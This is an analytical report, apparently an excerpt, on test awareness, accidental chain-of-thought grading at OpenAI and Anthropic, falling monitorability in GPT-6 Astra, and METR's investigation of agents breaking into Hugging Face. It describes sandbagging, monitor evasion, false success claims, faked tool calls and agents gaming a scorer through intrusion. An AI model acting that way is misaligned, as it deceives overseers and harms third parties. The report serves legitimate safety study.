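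In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined the broader habit of metagaming, which is reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or overseen when the task itself doesn't raise the subject. Metagaming increased in both alignment and capability tests over the same stage of training. Longer reasoning does not explain the rise. In one environment, the number of words stayed roughly constant while metagaming grew.

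Impossible tasks seem especially likely to provoke metagaming. One of OpenAI's tests gives a model a software fix that can't be made and checks whether the model falsely claims success. Metagaming appeared in 62.1 per cent of runs late in the capabilities stage and in 58.3 per cent with the released model. One model's reasoning included speculation about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its work. In the planted-flag test, too, Astra's metagaming was mostly about whether the exercise was deliberately impossible.

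Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. It may misjudge what the graders want, or act carelessly because it thinks the situation isn't real. In several of OpenAI's environments, misbehaviour stayed frequent as metagaming increased. In another, where high scores would supposedly block the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent of runs between the capabilities stage and release, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent.

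Awareness of being tested weakens the evidence most when an evaluation finds no misbehaviour. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a canary, and it recognises the canary in 270 of 300 runs, none of which show misbehaviour. Only the other 30 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise the test, so the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour in such cases is about 10 per cent instead of 1. Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 50.6 per cent of samples at maximum reasoning effort, and therefore considers the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests to be little evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Astra may have recognised the tests more often than this, since a model can recognise a test without writing about it.

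### Attempts to get around awareness

One response is to make the tasks more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra redo that step with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6 per cent of these runs, compared with 0.76 per cent of the original conversations, which came from a mix of models. The 9.6 per cent is far below the rate in Apollo's tests, although the tasks and methods differ too much for a precise comparison. When a language model compared each simulated run with the original, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6 per cent of the time, where perfect realism would give 50 per cent.

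Ordinary tasks are more realistic, but most contain no planted opportunity to misbehave. A monitor therefore has to decide what counts as misbehaviour, and its blind spots matter again. Serious cases are also rare. The monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also repeated the comparison without the tasks on which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. On the remaining tasks, Astra had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53 per cent fewer on the full set. Test awareness that the models mentioned in their reasoning therefore doesn't explain Astra's advantage, though awareness they didn't mention still could.

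Researchers could also try to suppress a model's awareness of being tested, by weakening the activations that represent it, and then repeat the canary tasks. If the model misbehaved more, its awareness had probably been holding the misbehaviour back. But changing activations can have side effects, such as the false confessions that Sheshadri and colleagues got when they tried to make a model more honest. Researchers therefore also need to run the tasks with an unrelated activation change of the same size, to see whether the disturbance alone produces misbehaviour.

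Training models not to think about graders is riskier, because they may only stop writing about them. In a test where models could falsify a log, metagaming (reasoning about the test or its grader) fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent between o3's capabilities training and its release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model became honest or learned to give the expected answer without mentioning the test. It wants to use the metagaming that models still write down to check other detection methods, before it disappears from the text.

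### How training uses up a canary

Choosing between models by their canary scores gradually overfits to the test. Training on near-copies of the test can make it uninformative much faster. Suppose a developer's model fails the altered prime-number test. The developer can easily use a language model to generate thousands of other problems whose tests contradict their descriptions, then reward the failing model for reporting the contradictions. That model may get a perfect score on ImpossibleBench because it has learned to look for contradictions. This skill is useful, but the score no longer shows whether the model would hard-code answers when the tests are correct and the problem is too hard for it.

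A canary string doesn't prevent this, because the new problems don't contain it. Writing fresh test problems by the same recipe doesn't help much, since the model has learned the pattern rather than particular answers. The developer needs to give the model a different kind of opportunity to misbehave, such as a planted flag or a restriction it could get around.

OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to imitate its planted-flag test, although its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. It created the test of warnings only after Astra had finished training, so that test could not have influenced the model. If the developer uses the failures to design training for its next model, it will need a new test for that model.

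OpenAI points out that this cycle could also favour metagaming. Developers turn misbehaviour they catch in deployment into new evaluations and then improve their models' scores on them, which may select for models that misbehave only where they expect nobody to notice. Tests based on past incidents also don't cover kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown. Help Net Security reports that AISI regards finding such failures as an urgent, open technical question.

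## What developers and outside reviewers report from frontier models

Developers can deliberately train on tasks that resemble a held-out test, so that the test is no longer truly held out. OpenAI and Anthropic have also accidentally let graders see models' reasoning during training, and released the resulting models before noticing the mistake.

### Accidental grading at OpenAI

OpenAI's graders were language models that scored a record of each training attempt, and the score fed into the reward. During part of the reinforcement learning for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, that record included the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of attempts. OpenAI found the problem after it built a system that automatically detects grading that included the chain of thought and ran it on past training runs.

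Redwood Research reviewed a draft of OpenAI's account before publication. OpenAI gave two main reasons to think that the models' reasoning was still informative: showing the chain of thought to the graders had no easily measured effect on their scores, and OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the monitorability score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

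The reviewer concluded that this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern that the news had caused about deploying the models. A large effect had been plausible beforehand, and both results count against it. They are much weaker evidence against a small effect on something the score doesn't measure.

Graders that saw the model's reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders without the reasoning agreed with each other when given slightly different prompts. If a small change of prompt alters 3 per cent of verdicts, this comparison could easily miss an effect of the reasoning on 1 per cent of them.

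All the published evidence is consistent with the earlier scenario, in which a model learns to leave rare admissions of bad goals out of its reasoning. In the reviewer's version, the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1 per cent of the affected attempts, and the grader penalises only those mentions.

The penalty in this scenario would fall on 1.5 per cent × 0.1 per cent of attempts, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) If the whole run contained ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses, the penalised attempts would still contain about 150 million. OpenAI ran experiments in which similar pressure failed to change several properties of the reasoning, and all but one of the experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models. The reviewer found this evidence compelling for the properties OpenAI tested, such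 as how confident the reasoning sounds, but thought that rare admissions of bad goals might respond to training at a very different speed.

The reviewer estimated a roughly 3 per cent chance that training had suppressed such admissions. If it had, the chain of thought would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage. The main loss would be evidence that the model had bad goals in the first place.

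How reassuring this is depends on how much one trusts OpenAI. The reviewer found the case very reasonable assuming the missing details would support it, but not at all convincing assuming OpenAI had chosen what to report in order to persuade. After reading an early version of the review, OpenAI added answers to the most important questions. It did not publish the scale of the training, which is commercially sensitive, and without that figure outsiders can't calculate how much pressure training put on the reasoning.

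### Repeated errors at Anthropic

Anthropic had made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three incidents:

- A technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.
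- An earlier, separate error affected under 0.01 per cent of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.
- Anthropic also exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because it had not settled whether it wanted to avoid doing so.

Redwood mainly criticises Anthropic for not changing its procedures after the second of these errors. It estimates that noticing the largest error would have taken a few hours, and that a fairly reliable check on new training tasks would have taken one person a couple of weeks. Redwood calls its account of what happened inside Anthropic wild speculation, but simple arithmetic supports part of it. If 8 per cent of episodes expose the reasoning, a random sample of 100 has a more than 99.9 per cent chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. The same audit would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of catching the error that affected under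 0.01 per cent of samples.

Redwood suggests a better test for rare errors. The developer changes only the chain of thought in a recorded attempt and scores the attempt again. If the score changes by more than its usual random variation, the reward depends on the chain of thought. A program can repeat this over a very large number of attempts.

The damage depends on what the graders rewarded and how often the reasoning changed their scores, so Anthropic's 8 per cent figure doesn't mean it did five times as much damage as OpenAI, whose figure was 1.5 per cent. Anthropic relied little on the chain of thought in its published case that the models were safe, and Redwood accepts that protecting it was not one of the company's top priorities. Redwood worries more that a company that repeatedly makes this mistake may make similar ones, such as training on tasks that too closely resemble its tests.

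In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI later disclosed that some of the reasoning it had published had come under training pressure. Informed outsiders who had read a good deal of that reasoning had not been able to tell.

### How a later model can inherit the problem

Developers often begin training a new model by having it imitate transcripts from an older one. If the older model has learned to leave certain things out of its reasoning, the new one may learn to do the same. No grader reads the reasoning during the new model's training, so a scan of that run would find nothing wrong. To detect this kind of transfer, the developer has to know which models produced the training data and how it trained them.

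Redwood Research reports that OpenAI sometimes trains on earlier models' outputs. It considers it very plausible that either this or spillover from training on outputs matters more than the small amount of accidental grading. A reader of the review suggested that imitation could be harmful even if the older model's reasoning was fully informative, because the new model might learn that its reasoning should look presentable. The reader guessed that this matters little if the imitation comes before reinforcement learning. Nobody has published a measurement that would settle these questions.

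Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models put much less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do, largely because of training, though he thinks the accidents are not the main cause. Claude sometimes reasons in its output and doesn't distinguish sharply between reasoning and output, which makes spillover likely. If he is right, Claude's chain of thought could remain less informative even if Anthropic fixed every faulty grader.

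### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's second argument rested on its monitorability score, which comes from a set of tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*. The score is

monitorability = share of misbehaviour flagged × share of good behaviour not flagged

A monitor that flags 80 per cent of hacks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Flipping a coin scores 0.25. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here, because a monitor that never flags anything is 99 per cent accurate on a model that cheats 1 per cent of the time, even though it scores 0 on this measure.

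Scoring a monitor requires cases where the truth is known, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations that establish it in three ways. Some use tasks where the result reveals the behaviour, such as an impossible coding problem whose tests the model can pass only by cheating. Others use mathematics and physics problems that require certain theorems, and check whether the monitor can find one of them in the model's reasoning. The rest change one thing in the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.

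With this last method, a model may pick the hinted answer without using the hint. Suppose a model guesses at random among four options and so picks the hinted one 25 per cent of the time. With the hint present, it follows the hint in 80 per cent of cases and guesses in the rest, which raises the figure to 85 per cent. The researchers can observe only the 60-point rise, so they give the monitor a perfect sensitivity score if it flags at least 60/85, or 71 per cent, of the hinted answers. But the hint produced 80/85, or 94 per cent, of them, so a monitor could miss a quarter of the answers the hint produced and still get a perfect score. This gap disappears when the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint, so OpenAI recommends tasks where it rarely does.

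Monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that read only the actions and answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also tracked the score through two large reinforcement learning runs. It rose early in both and then mostly held steady, apart from a considerable dip midway through training for GPT-5.1 Codex Max. All the monitors were OpenAI models, so they may have been better at reading other OpenAI models' reasoning than an outside monitor would be.

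In an experiment directly relevant to Redwood's scenario, researchers deliberately trained two models, each about the size of o4-mini, to obscure their reasoning. They rewarded one for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict, and its score fell sharply. By late in training, its chain of thought sometimes consisted of a single filler word, such as "Weasel". They penalised the other only for mentioning three topics, including reward hacking. Its overall score did not fall, and it decreased slightly on only one of the 13 evaluations. The researchers suspect that the three topics came up too rarely in training for the penalty to have much effect. Still, the result shows that an average score can stay the same when the damage is limited to a few topics, and that an evaluation that doesn't cover those topics would miss it.

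The score can also fall when nothing is wrong. During o3's training, the sandbagging tests made its reasoning seem less informative over time. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced this apparent decline to chance. The model had almost stopped sandbagging, so most of the remaining apparent cases were ordinary wrong answers, and the monitor was right not to flag them. The researchers had run each problem 30 times with the prompt that invited sandbagging and 30 times without it. They now use 60 per cent of the runs to decide whether a problem shows a real effect, and calculate the score from the rest. Under this rule, too few problems qualified late in training for OpenAI to report a score.

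In the same article, OpenAI promised to publish monitorability results with its future frontier reasoning models for as long as such monitoring remains important to its safety strategy. It also restated its aim to avoid putting strong optimisation pressure directly on the chain of thought.

Google DeepMind has a simpler measure that needs no known cases of misbehaviour. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rate how readable and complete a model's reasoning is, much as Anwar and colleagues did. Several frontier models scored well. The researchers warn that this measures reasoning under normal conditions and can't replace tests in which a model tries to evade the monitor.

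### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In early 2026 these measurements were mostly encouraging. OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor, in connection with a study of controllability, or how well a model can deliberately steer its chain of thought. Low controllability helps monitoring, because a model that can't control its reasoning will have trouble hiding things in it. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that models almost universally failed to control their reasoning, and that GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first model for which OpenAI published a controllability figure.

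Results changed in September with GPT-6 Astra, which followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 60.9 per cent of cases when its chains of thought were about 1,000 tokens long, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is also less monitorable than Sol and less likely to write down incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, which suggests that the risk is greatest for misbehaviour that requires little reasoning.

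OpenAI's deployed monitor reads actions as well as reasoning, and Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that monitors of this kind still work reliably. However, The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" for Astra than for Sol. Full context includes both the reasoning and the actions.

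The cause of the fall in monitorability is disputed. OpenAI attributes it to greater intelligence and denies that direct pressure on the reasoning or a change of architecture caused it. A critical commentary, *Astra is hard to monitor*, accepts that capability explains much of the decline but argues that something else must have contributed, because the drop is larger than earlier trends would predict. It notes that Astra's controllability rose during training, although OpenAI's research had found that reinforcement learning reduces controllability. It also suggests that newer training data may contain many descriptions of how companies monitor reasoning.

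Another suspected cause is recurrent depth, a design that passes the same text through some of the model's layers more than once so the model can do more computation before writing anything. Astra uses a small amount of it, and OpenAI believes the effect on monitoring has been minimal. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody can read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

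If OpenAI's explanation is right, a developer could keep a held-out monitor out of the reward, prevent every leak, and still learn less from the reasoning of each new model. If the commentary is right, the developer could remove the cause of at least some of this loss. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, because Astra differs from Sol in capability, data and architecture.

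OpenAI warned that it would soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour if later models declined in the same way. The commentary argues that confidence should already be lower, because some of OpenAI's evidence that Astra is well aligned comes from reading its chain of thought. This objection is fair for counts of how often Astra's reasoning mentions a test or a plan to deceive, but it applies less to results based on what Astra did, such as leaving the planted flag alone.

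OpenAI concludes that the results strengthen the case for auditing alignment in ways that don't depend on the chain of thought. It is investigating monitors that read activations, along with training methods that would make reasoning more informative without rewarding concealment. It also hopes to learn what made Astra's reasoning more controllable and to reverse that in future training.

### Cases where one channel showed what another missed

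A decline in monitoring through one channel is less serious if another still works. The commentary reports that monitors that read only Astra's actions did better than they had with earlier models, while monitors that read only its reasoning did worse. A single combined score would have hidden these opposite changes. Actions alone don't show whether a wrong answer on a test is deliberate or an honest mistake, which is why OpenAI worries most about sandbagging.

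*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that in earlier training runs at OpenAI, text in a model's final answer fooled the monitors on a few occasions. The text looked as if the model had written it to win over a reward model, which scores answers during training. A monitor that read only the reasoning would not have seen it. Monitors that read everything generally perform best, but they also give a model more places to persuade them.

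Questioning a model afterwards can also help a monitor detect misbehaviour. OpenAI asked its models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done something "sketchy", and gave the monitor the new replies. This improved monitorability, but by less when the monitor saw only the model's answer and not its reasoning. The models had disclosed less in their answers to the user than in their chains of thought.

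The UK AI Security Institute tested how much mathematics Astra can do without written reasoning, an ability that reading transcripts could not have revealed. According to the commentary, Astra could solve problems that take a person about 30 minutes, compared with the 5 to 9 minutes its general ability would have suggested. This would help explain why its reasoning reveals less. But the institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result. The institute also had too little time to finish testing whether Astra could get past monitors while working as an agent, which would have been the closest test to real use.

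Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo's July 2026 external assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage included versions saved before release. Comparing such versions can show when in training a behaviour appeared, which testing only the released model can't.

The cases from Astra and its predecessors all involve text or behaviour. According to the commentary, OpenAI does not yet use other methods of examining a model's internals, so there has been little chance to find cases where activations contradict the chain of thought.

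### An outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside review of such an incident so far. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, working under contract, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

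Their two main records were more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another on an improvised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original reasoning. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They aimed to make it look as if they had succeeded, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

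The investigators checked the two records against each other by picking 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90 per cent of that activity.

On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way over-represents agents that took part in the attack and gives little information about the rest. After METR raised the problem, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for use of the message board, and METR substantially revised its report. If the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned, its conclusions would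 have rested on the narrower sample.

The agents had some ability to alter both records. Some agents wrongly assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts, and looked for ways to falsify them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which the recorded command was not the one the agent had run. All the examples METR found were small, obvious experiments. Agents also gained administrator access to the system behind the message board by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied its contents. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the messages, but cannot rule it out. Independent records were valuable in the payment experiments described earlier because an attacker could forge only one of them, whereas here the same agents could, at least in principle, have changed both.

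The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. Sol was one of the models in the incident and had produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description. The first Sol reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR had Sol look again, and the second reviewer suggested that the first might have been too harsh, since other agents had approved the plan.

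This looks like the leniency that Goel and colleagues measured when language models graded answers from models similar to themselves. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied but acknowledges that it might have missed a lie. A reviewer model from another developer would have been a useful check, although models from different companies share many errors.

The agreed scope excluded several of the most important questions, so METR did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. METR also could not run new tests on the unreleased model that produced most of the transcripts, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to trace misbehaviour to particular training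 runs, and that a full investigation might take weeks or months.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in METR's private report, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but it admits that wanting companies to remain willing to invite investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. The review therefore provides strong evidence about what most of these agents did and wrote during one week, but almost no evidence about why training produced agents that would do it.

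### Incidents that no report contains

All these reports begin with something that somebody noticed. One might hope to estimate the rest with a method that biologists use to count animals. If two monitors work independently, the number of incidents is roughly

total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

Suppose a reasoning monitor finds 40 incidents, an action monitor finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The monitors have found 50 different incidents between them, so about 10 remain undetected. Suppose there are also 40 incidents that neither monitor could ever detect, because they need no written reasoning and look like normal work. The true total is then 100, but the estimate is still 60 because the lists haven't changed. The estimate covers only incidents that at least one monitor had some chance of finding.

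Developers also decide what to look for and what to publish. OpenAI found its grading errors because it had built a scanner, and a company without one would have had nothing to disclose. The number of incidents a company reports is therefore a poor guide to how careful it is, and a company that reports none may not have looked. For this reason, Redwood thanked OpenAI and Anthropic for their openness while criticising what they had disclosed.

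The number of outside reviewers is also small. Greenblatt was one of METR's three investigators, contributed to Redwood's review of OpenAI's grading and gave his views in Redwood's article on Anthropic. His experience probably improved each review, but the reviews may also share his blind spots, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.
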